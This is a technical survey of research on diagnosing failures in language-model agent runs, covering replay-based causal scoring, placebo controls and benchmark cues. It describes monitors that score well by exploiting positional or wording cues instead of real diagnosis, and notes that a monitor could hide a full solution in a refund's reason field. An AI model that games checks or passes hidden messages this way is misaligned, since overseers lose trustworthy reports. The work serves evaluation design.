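In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how a snapshot can pass a reasonable check and still be wrong. They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so any difference had to come from the restoration. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. Using a hash, a short fingerprint of the saved data, they confirmed that the copies were identical, and in all 24 states the five copies then behaved identically.

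However, the restored copies did not always behave like the original run. They differed from it in 9 of the 24 states when tool calls failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when calls failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they matched one another. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference. Rebuilding the state by re-executing the recorded actions also worked in all 24 states.

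The script retried each tool until it worked, so the final result was the same in every case. A developer who compared only final results would have concluded that the replay was perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such differences between a replay and the original run affect a language-model agent.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a rule for testing claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. The researcher should restore the run to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. The researcher might repair an earlier error, insert a new one, attribute the same words to a different source, or replace the history with neutral text of the same length. Researchers who don't test every case this way can use an estimation method that others have checked against actual re-runs.

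They also want a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run when nobody has edited the history. The reference is either the original run continuing live or a state rebuilt from the recorded actions. The researcher sets the required rate in advance. The random-number experiment shows why it isn't enough for restored runs to agree only with one another.

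How closely a restored run must match the live run depends on the claim. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run needs exact replay, with every random choice repeated. If the claim is about success rates, restored and live runs only need to succeed equally often, within a stated margin, over repeated continuations. The researcher should also show that the test would have detected a difference if there had been one.

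Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, none of four pairs of replies matched, but all 34 repeated calls matched on a system they controlled. Comparing success rates is therefore the realistic option for most commercial agents, though it requires many more runs.

A workshop paper proposes the standard, but neither of the paper's experiments applies it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the replay methods they examined publishes a measured certificate, including several that restore a run and continue it.

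### How ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026, preprint) uses re-execution replay to score monitors. Its test cases are failures that occurred naturally, without planted faults, while agents did office work for a simulated online shop.

The monitor reads a complete failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. It answers with a step t and one replacement action a′. The software restores the shop to the moment before step t, carries out a′, and lets the same agent continue k = 5 times. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action, aₜ, in place of a′. Y is 1 for a continuation that completes the task and 0 for one that does not, and the score is

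ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

Canale and Soulis call this score causal repair and report it in percentage points. The second term, the placebo, measures how often the agent recovers by itself from that step, including any effect of the restart. Both sets of continuations go through the same restoration, so the difference between them comes from the replacement action and from chance.

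The monitor cannot send advice to the agent. The software deletes free-text explanations and shortens other text, because the monitor could otherwise write the whole solution into the "reason" field of a refund.

The simulated shop, OpsWorld, has customers, orders, internal documents, support tickets and three warehouses. Its 15 basic tools always give the same reply to the same request in the same state. To restore a run, the software repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that every reply matches the log byte for byte. A program then checks the outcome, including each refund to the cent, so no language model judges success.

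The tasks contain traps. An agent working out compensation for late deliveries may have to choose between a current and an outdated policy, deduct earlier refunds, apply an annual limit, and find a memo that moves the promised dates because of a strike. At the hardest level, some of the information is in photographed forms or QR codes.

#### Choosing failures that repeat

A run that failed by bad luck would make a poor test item, because almost any restart would fix it. Four small models made nearly all of the 792 first attempts at OpsWorld tasks, and 124 attempts ended in a clean failure. Canale and Soulis had the agents retry each failed task twice and kept the 78 cases in which at least one retry also failed.

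They then restored each failed run to its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and replayed the agent's own action five times. They kept the failure if at most one continuation succeeded. This left 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps and had a mean success rate of 3.5% in the calibration replays.

Five continuations are a coarse filter. If the agent recovers from a failure 30% of the time, that failure still has a 53% chance of passing (0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴). The filter also tests only one point in each run, and the agent may recover more often from another point.

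#### Thirteen diagnoses of one failure

In one of the 62 failures, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued its last refund, of 2.66 euros, at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The only problem the checker reported was that the required email was missing or incomplete. The table lists the answers of all thirteen models that Canale and Soulis tested as monitors.

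| Correction | Models | Successes with correction | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

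The agent had also called the email tool at step 43. The models that scored +80 called the same tool with different contents, so scoring only the choice of tool would not distinguish the failure from the repair.

The answer at step 42 is one step earlier, so a benchmark that allows a one-step margin would accept it. But the checker had no objection to the refund of 2.66 euros, so the new amount was presumably wrong, and the agent could not take the money back. The placebo did well at the same step because it repeated the correct refund and gave the agent a new chance to write the email. At step 43 the placebo sent the inadequate email again, and only one continuation recovered.

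With only five runs per condition, the evidence from a single failure is still limited. If the email made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5/5 against 1/5 would occur about 5% of the time by Fisher's exact test, and one at least as uneven as 0/5 against 3/5 would occur 17% of the time. The nine answers at step 43 also share the same five placebo runs, so an unusual result in those runs would affect all nine scores.

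#### Scores over all 62 failures

The best model, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. They estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two of the leading models would take about 84 failures, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 337.

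The settings affect scores at least as much as many of the differences between models do. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting because, at that setting, their reasoning would have used up the space for an answer. With more space and the highest setting, Haiku's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on each failure changed by an average of 21 points.

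To see how much success comes from restarting alone, Canale and Soulis chose a random step in each run and replayed the agent's own action there. The agent then completed the task in 27.7% of continuations. In a benchmark without a placebo, this procedure would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures, although it involves no diagnosis. With the placebo subtracted, it scored −0.6.

The correction lowered the models' raw success rates less, by about 2 to 12 points. This is probably partly because about 60% of their answers named a step in the last quarter of the run, when the agent had few decisions left to make again. When a model chose a step in the first quarter, the placebo succeeded in 19% of continuations. The placebo never succeeded at the final step, because repeating the last action reproduces the recorded failure.

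Canale and Soulis also compared causal repair with an agreement score, the share of failures in which a model picked the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement score, at 87%, but came eighth in causal repair. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

That correlation is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears, because the labels came from other models rather than from people who had studied the runs. The ranking by causal repair is also unstable. When the 62 failures were randomly split in half, the two halves' rankings of the models had an average correlation of only 0.47, so much of the difference between the repair and agreement rankings could be noise. Within the failures, repair and agreement were related. Answers that matched the majority step had an average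 repair of +48.1, compared with +30.5 for the others.

### The earliest step that helps and the latest

Zhang and colleagues used replay to label the natural failures in *AgenTracer*. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a corrected action for one step at a time, starting from the first. It could see the correct solution but was told to fix the local mistake without giving the whole solution away. After each correction, the agents finished the run once. The search stopped at the first correction that led to success, and that step became the label.

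This follows the definition of a decisive mistake, which selects the earliest step, but chance can make it blame the wrong step. Suppose an agent's only mistake is to type 400 instead of 40 in its seventh action, and it makes this mistake in one run out of ten. A replay from the first action will usually succeed because the agent redoes the seventh action and usually gets it right, so the method blames the harmless first action. Even if the agent makes the mistake nine times out of ten, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one of the six replays from earlier actions will succeed by luck.

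*CausalFlow* (2026) tries up to K corrections at each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. This reduces the risk of missing a repairable step because of one poor correction. It also makes a step more likely to look responsible by chance.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with chance by repeating each test and choosing the latest step instead of the earliest. The method lets the same agent choose again at a step, rather than correcting its action, then runs the rest of the task many times and measures how far the rate of bad outcomes falls.

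In this example, the slip is in the seventh action. Choosing again at any earlier action also lowers the failure rate, because the agent then reaches the seventh action afresh. Choosing again after the money has left no longer helps. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which is the last point where a new decision could still have saved the run. This correctly picks out the seventh action. But if an agent misread the refund policy early on and had one last chance to notice, the method would pick that last chance instead of the misreading.

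Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent misreads the price and then skips a final check, and each mistake has a 30% chance of recurring when its step is re-run. Re-running from the first mistake lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, because both mistakes would have to recur. Re-running from the second lowers it to 30%, because the first mistake is already in the saved run. The two reductions, 91 and 70 points, add up to 161 points, well over the original failure rate of 100%.

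Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be held fixed. Holding the first mistake fixed when the other is still open raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%. Holding it fixed when the other is already fixed raises the rate from 30% to 100%. Its share is therefore

½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455,

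and the second mistake receives the same. Shah's estimates in a simulated case with these odds were 0.44 and 0.45. The evidence so far comes from small artificial models with known causes, not from real agent failures.

### Controls in other replay methods

*DoVer* tests a proposed cause by intervening in the run. Similarly, REFLECT, a method by Lin, Wang and colleagues, inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation at the suspected step and runs the agent again.

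According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT also has controls that insert a placebo message or put the repair at the wrong step. ReplayRCA is therefore not the first method to use placebos in replay, but Canale and Soulis claim only that earlier methods did not score every answer against a paired placebo at the same step. REFLECT runs its repairs at temperature 0 and its controls at 0.2, so some of the difference between their results could come from the temperature.

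Luan and colleagues used SymTrace to ask how much of the apparent success of repair methods is luck. They collected 536 failures of three agent systems on web tasks. When they restarted a failed task without SymTrace, the same failure returned in 68% of attempts, even with the model's temperature at 0. With SymTrace, the same failure returned in 81%. So a developer who reruns a failed task once and sees it succeed has learned little about the original failure.

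Restarting the whole task, with or without general criticism of the failed answer, repaired at most 37 failures (6.9%) in three attempts. A single intervention at a suspicious step repaired 108 (20.1%). The intervention both described the problem to the agents and gave them a better place to resume, so the comparison with full restarts doesn't show which of the two helped.

### When a repair is not the cause

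A correction can work without fixing the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A monitor can make the agent read the policy at step 5 or issue the right amount at step 40, and either correction can receive full marks. They defend this scoring on the grounds that an operator mainly wants a correction that works. But a developer who corrects only the amount at step 40 has not stopped the agent from skipping the policy in the next run.

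For the planted price in the refund run, the gap is wider. ReplayRCA lets a monitor replace only the agent's actions, and the fault at step 3 is in a reply from the database. If the database still returns 400, querying it again will not help. The monitor could earn full marks for entering 40 at step 7 without identifying where the wrong price came from. A benchmark of planted faults still needs its answer key to test whether the monitor found the source.

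An experimenter can, however, use replay to check whether the answer key names the right cause. Shah's method lets her replace a tool's reply as well as an action, so she could restore the price of 40 at step 3, let the agent continue several times, and compare the results with continuations that keep 400. If the agent fails just as often with the right price, something else made the run fail, and the answer key should not list the planted fault as the cause.

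A correct diagnosis of one mistake can also score zero if the run contains others that the replacement action does not correct. In ReplayRCA, the average repair was +13.4 points for the 13 failures with three or more kinds of error in the final state, compared with +73.5 for the 12 failures with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation.

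The score also depends on the agent, which still has to understand the right document after a monitor gets it to open it. Forty-one of the 62 failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a stronger agent might have made better use of the same hints. This is difficult to test because stronger agents fail less predictably. Canale and Soulis initially had Qwen 3.8 Flash attempt 70 tasks three times each. They found only three repeatable failures and discarded all three when the agent recovered in at least 60% of the calibration replays.

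Outside a simulation, the largest obstacle is returning the agent's surroundings to their earlier state. A shop cannot unsend an email, and reversing a refund creates a new transaction instead of removing the old one. *Lost in Recovery* notes that resets are often impossible on live websites and operating systems, and Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects. A developer could test the refund diagnosis in a copy of the shop, but the copy would have to reproduce the payment system's delays, limits and error messages wherever they affect what the agent does next.

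## Cues that give the planted step away

A monitor can correctly name step 3 of the refund run as the faulty step without noticing that the price is wrong. For example, every planted price in the benchmark might be a round number, while the shop's real prices end in cents. The experimenter might usually plant the fault at the third step, or the software that alters the database's reply might drop the timestamp. A monitor could learn any of these cues and use it to pick the labelled step without checking what happened in the run. It would score well on the benchmark but be of little use to the shop, because a wrong price that the database returns by accident has none of these cues.

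The cues in this example lie in the step's text, its position, and the way the experimenter built the data. Xu and Gao devised four tests of whether a benchmark contains such cues and whether relying on them raises scores. They call the tests input restriction, cue following, residual accuracy and aggregation, and none of them needs new labels.

### Finding the fault from one step's wording

Input restriction means giving a simple program only part of each run and measuring how often it still finds the labelled step. To look for text cues, the experimenter uses a program that scores every step separately and picks the step with the highest score:

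Ŷ = arg max s(xₜ, t, T), for 1 ≤ t ≤ T.

Here xₜ is the text of step t, T is the number of steps in the run, and s is the score. The program reads the text of each step separately, so it cannot detect a conflict between a price in one step and a payment in another. If it still finds the labelled step, a monitor could also do well on the benchmark without comparing steps.

Xu and Gao trained a word-frequency classifier to find the planted error in runs of ALFAgent, the text-game agent in Who&When Pro. There are 311 runs, each with 30 steps and one planted error. The classifier gives each word or pair of words a weight and adds up the weights in a step. Trained on some tasks and tested on others, it found the labelled step in all 311 runs. It did just as well when given only the agent's recorded reasoning, but without that reasoning it found only 21.2% of the errors.

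In one of these runs, the agent has to find a book and put it on the sofa. At step 7, it notes that the book is not in the drawer it just opened. At step 8, which contains the planted error, it reasons that the book "has been accounted for" and sets off for the sofa. A reader would normally find this error by comparing the two steps, but the classifier picked step 8 without seeing step 7. The words with the largest weights included "already", "so" and "now", which suit an agent that declares part of its task finished too soon. Some planted errors also contain set phrases such as "Repetitive loop". When Xu and Gao deleted these phrases and retrained the classifier, it still found 98.4% of the errors.

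The same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs of smolagents, the only other text system in the collection that records the agent's reasoning at each step.

The classifier may be detecting plainly stated mistakes, which could also help it catch natural failures, or it may be detecting the style of text that the injection produces. In another ALFAgent run, for example, the agent argues that a CD will do in place of a cellphone because both are small media devices. That sounds wrong even out of context, and an agent that made the mistake without interference might use similar words. Xu and Gao say that their tests do not separate the two explanations.

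### Moving a cue to see whether the monitor uses it

ALFAgent's runs contain a second cue, which a program can use without interpreting the text. The recorded reasoning stops at the planted step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning correctly identifies the planted step in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%).

That a cue exists does not prove that a particular monitor uses it. To test for this, Xu and Gao move the cue, leave the error where it is, and check whether the monitor's answer moves too. Let f(X) be the monitor's answer for run X, c(X) the step the cue points to, and m(X) the edited run. Using only the runs where the monitor originally named c(X) and the edit moved the cue, they calculate the follow rate:

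F = P[f(m(X)) = c(m(X))].

If the monitor simply names the last step with reasoning, F is 1.

For ALFAgent, Xu and Gao had a language model write a sentence of plausible reasoning for every empty step after the error, so that the reasoning ran to step 30. The table shows how often each monitor found the error before and after this edit. They fine-tuned some of the models on the benchmark's labels and tested each of these only on tasks left out of its training. They trained each of these models twice, so the table gives two figures for each.

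| Monitor | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Word classifier, reasoning only | 100.0% | 91.0% |

On the original runs, the fine-tuned models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, although one of them has only 1.5 billion parameters. They lost 31 to 99 points when the reasoning continued past the error, while the models without fine-tuning lost at most 9. The word classifier also lost 9 points, even though it scores each step alone and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops. The added text can therefore explain only a small part of the fine-tuned models' losses.

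The follow rate alone would not have shown this. In each training run, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved from the old end of the reasoning to step 30. The answers that became wrong all fell after the error, mostly towards the end of the run. These models depended on where the reasoning stopped but did not follow the simple rule that Xu and Gao had in mind, so the test must also measure the loss of accuracy.

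A further check by Xu and Gao supports this reading. When they added a stock sentence to every step after the error, the scores of two of the fine-tuned models fell by 1.3 and 59.2 points. Neither score fell when they instead added the sentence to every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning in place.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 seem to use neither cue much. None of their 361 correct answers at the old end of the reasoning moved to step 30. Removing the reasoning lowered both models' accuracy by more than 40 points, so they do need it, but rewording it at the faulty step made almost no difference. The rewording is a weaker test than it appears, because the word classifier still found 273 of the 285 reworded errors. GPT-4.1 found only 8 of the 53 errors (15%) identified as a loop in the reasoning, compared with 68% of the others.

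This problem affects the labels a developer would use to train a monitor, as well as the scores. A monitor trained on ALFAgent's runs and then used on refund runs with reasoning at every step would probably flag a step later than the one with the fault.

### When the last step is usually right

In most of the other text systems in Who&When Pro, the planted step's position gives it away instead. Xu and Gao tried a rule that always names either the last or the next-to-last step, chosen separately for each system. It was right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs and 78.8% of the MathChat runs, but in only two ALFAgent runs. On the video runs, always naming the last step had an average accuracy of 63.3% across two systems, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

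A monitor with a lower score than such a rule may still find errors that the rule misses. Residual accuracy is the monitor's accuracy on exactly those runs. Let G be the share of all runs that only the monitor gets right, and L the share that only the rule gets right. Runs where both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so

monitor's accuracy − rule's accuracy = G − L.

In DeepVideoDiscovery, one of the two video systems, the last step is the faulty one in 123 of 168 runs. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the remaining 45 errors, a residual accuracy of 60%, but missed 39 of the errors at the last step, so G − L is (27 − 39)/168, or about −7 percentage points. Residual accuracy alone would have made GPT-4.1 look better than it was. In the other video system, where every error is at one of the last two steps, GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 runs and scored almost the same as the rule of always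 naming the last step.

An experimenter can choose where to plant faults, but people who label natural failures can create the same positional cue through their definitions. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench from runs of τ-bench, which simulates airline bookings and shop orders. The failures in SILENT-Bench are natural and silent, meaning that the agent misses its goal without a crash or an error code.

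Most of these failures are omissions. For example, a refund agent might look up the order, check the deadline and then hand the customer to a human colleague without issuing the refund. The agent could still have issued the refund at any point before it gave up, so no single action made the task impossible. SILENT-Bench labels the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end of the run. On three sets with many omissions, always choosing the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On a fourth set, where more of the failures came from harmful actions, it was correct only 15% of the time.

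Naagarajan and Streif used replay to find failures with a step that put the goal out of reach. After each step of a failed run, their program checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. It confirmed a step as decisive if the answer changed from yes to no there. In a separate collection of 596 failures, they could confirm such a step in only 66, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for shop tasks. They also scored the positional rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step. The best rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%). Guessing does well because many runs are very short.

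The other 530 failures also have causes. This replay test identifies when the goal became unreachable, whereas Zhang and colleagues define a decisive mistake as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. An agent that misreads the refund policy at step 4 and gives up at step 6 never makes the refund impossible, but correcting the misreading might well have made the run succeed.

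A monitor can also score badly only because nobody told it which step the label marks. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to name the decisive step on two of the airline sets. When they told it that the label for an omission marks the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on the other. Always naming the last step was still more accurate.

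### Positional lift

To subtract what position alone can achieve, Naagarajan and Streif define positional lift:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos,

where Acc(f) is the monitor's accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. In the nine-step refund run, these are steps 1, 5 and 9. (This L is unrelated to the losses in Xu and Gao's formula.) Choosing the best rule on the same runs used to score it would flatter the rule, so they choose it on a random half, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits.

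Suppose a shop has 200 labeled failed runs and uses 100 of them to choose a position rule. Always guessing the first, middle or last step is right 8, 15 or 60 times respectively, so the shop picks the last-step rule. On the other 100 runs, this rule is right 58 times and the monitor 64 times, which gives the monitor an accuracy of 64% but a positional lift of only 6 points. Another monitor, tested on runs where the best rule is right 12% of the time, might have an accuracy of 34% and a lift of 22 points. The second result is better evidence that a monitor used the content of the runs, despite the lower accuracy.

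A six-point lift could also be due to chance. If only the monitor is right on 20 runs and only the rule is right on 14, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.4. Naagarajan and Streif therefore report an interval and a paired test with each lift, and correct for the number of comparisons when they report several lifts together.

They applied the measure to published results on Who&When, including those of RAFFLES, which uses language models to reason about possible faults. On the short runs, the best of the three rules was to always name the first step, at 15.9%. On the Magentic-One runs, the best rule was to always name the last step, at 12.1%.

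| Runs | Method | Accuracy | Positional lift | Clear advantage over position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| Short | *AgenTracer*, given the task's answer | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| Short | *CORRECT* | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| Short | *AgenTracer*, not given the answer | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Short | Best original Who&When result | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| Magentic-One | CHIEF | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
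| Magentic-One | RAFFLES | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| Magentic-One | *AgenTracer* | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| Magentic-One | *CORRECT* | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Magentic-One | Best original Who&When result | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

The size of the lift depends on which rules the monitor is compared with. When Naagarajan and Streif allowed any fixed step number, always naming the second step was right in 26.0% of the short runs, compared with 14.2% for the best of the three rules under the same split-half procedure. The 26.0% figure is slightly higher than the best original Who&When result but well below the results for RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT.

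A positive lift beyond chance is evidence that a method used more than the positions those rules cover. A negative lift does not show that the method ignored the run, because a monitor can read every step and still be less accurate than a rule that happens to match the labels. Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 combinations of method and dataset themselves, and six had a clear advantage after correction. All six were language models looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, where position helps very little. None of the methods they tested on agent runs had one.

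Scoring by replay makes it harder to exploit the planted step's position, because naming the last step gets no credit unless the proposed action then repairs the run. Canale and Soulis tested this in ReplayRCA by making GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step in all 62 failed runs but letting it choose the replacement action. Its causal repair was +28.1 points, compared with +45.2 when it could also choose the step, a difference of 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28).

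This restricts the model much less than a rule that reads nothing would, because the model still read the whole run and wrote a suitable action. It could earn points legitimately when the run lacked only a final action, such as an email to the customer. The result also comes from a single model. Still, the last step was the most common choice among the other models in only 21% of the failures, so a rule that always picks the last step would have gained little even if the benchmark had used that most common choice as its label.

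### Leaks from how the data was built

Some leaks arise before an agent takes any step. In one part of *CatchBench*, the goal is to pick out the tools a task doesn't need from a list of those the agent may use. In one of its six data sources, the software that collected the lists always put the needed tool first and the tools an attacker would want after it. A rule that flags every tool but the first found all 510 unneeded tools in that source with no false alarms. The rule was not perfect on any other source, so a score pooled over all six would have hidden the leak.

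On the same source, a language model scored an F1 of 0.990, compared with 0.362 to 0.744 on the three sources where other models had supplied the labels. The model may have scored so high by recognising the attackers' tools by name or by following the order of the list. Shuffling the tools and asking the model again would help to distinguish these explanations. A benchmark of runs could give away the planted step in a similar way if, for instance, the software that changed a price also moved the price field to the end of the database's reply.

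A leak can also enter through the labels. For more than half of the tool lists, *CatchBench* counts a tool as unneeded only if two particular language models both flag it. If either model were tested, it would find every unneeded tool in those lists, because the answer key contains only tools it had already flagged. *CatchBench* therefore tests a third model. The same problem would arise if a model labelled a collection of failed runs and was later tested on them as a monitor.

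In *CatchBench*, planting faults also broke the pattern of file links, and this leak let a simple rule find every altered step. The methods tested as monitors did not use this rule, and the best of them ranked the altered step first in only 30.9% of the runs, compared with 3.2% for random choice. It is unknown how much of that difference comes from the broken pattern.

### Scores that reward blaming everyone

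A monitor can also score well by giving an answer so broad that it almost has to contain the right one. In *Aegis*, the correct answer is the set of faulty agents. Suppose two of a team's four agents are at fault. A developer would learn nothing from a monitor that blames all four, but that monitor has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2/3. A monitor that correctly names one of the two and accuses nobody else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it gets the same F1 score even though a developer would learn something from its answer.

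The aggregation test keeps every answer fixed and recalculates the score with another metric or weights each kind of failure differently. On AFTraj-2K, for example, which method ranks first depends on the mix of planted and natural failures. For *Aegis*, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that marks every agent as faulty in each of 600 conversations. Micro-F1 pools all the accusations before calculating precision and recall, while exact-set accuracy counts an answer as correct only when the monitor names all the faulty agents and no others.

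| Metric | Blame every agent | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| Recall | 70.2% | 45.1% |
| Micro-F1 | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Exact set | 1.5% | 20.7% |

The difference in micro-F1 could easily be due to chance, but the difference in exact sets is 19 points. *Aegis* also reports macro-F1, which averages the scores for the individual agent names. The rule scores higher than GPT-4.1 on that measure, 18.1% to 15.3%.

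Blaming every agent should give 100% recall, but some names in the answer key match no agent in the conversation, often because of capital letters or stray spaces. After Xu and Gao corrected for these mismatches, GPT-4.1 beat the blame-everyone rule by 4.3 points on micro-F1 and 19.5 on exact sets. The rule's precision rose to 48.4%, which is this high because each run contains several planted errors. In a team of four, blaming everyone gives an F1 score of 2/3 if two agents are at fault, but only 0.4 if one is.

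### Controls for a new benchmark

A builder who plans to plant wrong prices in refund runs can check for most of these problems before anyone uses the benchmark.

1. **Handle clean runs the same way.** The software that changes 40 to 400 should also intercept the reply in the clean twin and write back 40, and both runs should resume from that point. Any missing timestamp or change in formatting then appears in both. If a model writes the faulty step, it can also rewrite the matching clean step without adding an error.
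2. **Vary the position, and check it again after filtering.** If the planted step is equally likely to be any of a run's n steps, a positional rule is right with probability 1/n. Keeping only failed runs can undo this, because an agent has more time to recover from an early fault than from a late one.
3. **Run simple programs on partial input.** They can use the text of one step, the position, the presence or absence of each field, or the names of the agents, with training and test runs taken from different refunds. The builder should also plant an obvious giveaway to confirm that the programs would find one.
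4. **Move the cues that these programs find.** The edit has to leave the fault and its evidence in place. The builder then reports each monitor's follow rate and its loss of accuracy, next to the loss for a program that cannot see the cue.
5. **Publish the answer to every run.** Other researchers can then calculate gains and losses against a simple rule, separate the results by type of fault, and replace a lenient metric with a strict one.

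Passing these checks rules out only the cues that someone thought to test. For example, Xu and Gao found where ALFAgent's reasoning stops by looking at which fields were empty, which a classifier that scored each step separately could not have detected.

Repairing a benchmark can be harder than finding the cue. Discarding every run that a simple program solves would leave ALFAgent with no runs. Deleting the recorded reasoning would remove the point where it stops, but most of the planted errors are visible in that reasoning, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 15.1% without it. Adding invented reasoning to the later steps works as a test, but the finished log would contain reasoning the agent never produced. The cleaner repair is to rerun the agent from the planted step with its reasoning switched on and keep whatever it writes.

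## Whether planted faults resemble real failures

The mistakes an experimenter plants may not resemble the ones the refund agent makes by itself, so a benchmark that passes every test for leftover cues can still mislead the shop. As with error seeding, a monitor's score on planted faults applies to the shop only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

Planted faults can resemble natural ones in three ways: a planted wrong price can look like a real one, wrong prices can make up the same share of the benchmark as of the shop's failures, and the monitor that does best on planted faults can also do best on natural ones. A benchmark can match in one way but not another. Planted wrong prices might be indistinguishable from real ones but account for 80% of the benchmark and only 30% of real failures. Two monitors might both do much worse on real failures than on planted ones but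 still rank in the same order, which would be good enough for a shop that only has to choose between them.

A simple formula separates two sources of the gap between a monitor's planted and natural scores. Suppose faults of kind k make up a share wₖ of the planted faults and vₖ of the natural ones, and the monitor finds a share aₖ of the planted faults of that kind and bₖ of the natural ones. Then

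planted score − natural score = Σ (wₖ − vₖ) aₖ + Σ vₖ (aₖ − bₖ).

For example, the benchmark might contain 80% wrong prices and 20% misread deadlines, while the shop's failures are 30% wrong prices and 70% misread deadlines. A monitor finds 70% of the planted wrong prices and 40% of the planted misread deadlines, but only 60% and 30% of the natural ones. It scores 64% on the benchmark and 39% in the shop. Of the 25-point difference, 15 points come from the different mix of faults, and 10 come from natural faults being harder to find than planted ones of the same kind. A shop that knows its mix can reweight the benchmark to remove the 15 points, but it would need natural failures to measure the other 10.

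### What software testers found

Software researchers have compared planted and real bugs for decades. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, measured how easily tests detected real bugs, bugs planted by hand, and mutants, which are bugs generated by mechanical rules. The mutants were about as easy to detect as the real bugs, whereas the hand-planted bugs seemed harder to detect. The evidence was narrow because the real bugs all came from one program, but it suggested that bugs planted by hand are not necessarily more realistic than bugs generated by a mechanical rule.

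*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. Tests that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for code coverage. However, about 17% of the real bugs had no counterpart among the mutants that existing or improved rules could produce. A mutation score could therefore rank sets of tests sensibly without accounting for those bugs.

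These results do not transfer directly to agents. A test detects a mutant by running the program, whereas a monitor reads the faulty step. A language model has often written that step, so its wording, as well as the mistake itself, can affect whether the monitor detects the fault.

### Similar text and equal difficulty

Kong and colleagues compared the text of their planted failures with that of real ones through embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. One measure of whether two groups of texts are separate is the silhouette score. For each text, a is its average distance to the others in its own group, b is its average distance to the other group, and its score is

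(b − a) / max(a, b).

Kong and colleagues report an average silhouette score of 0.11, where a score near 1 means that the groups are far apart and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The distance from their planted data to real data was 0.521, only about 6% more than the distance of 0.490 between two sets of real failures.

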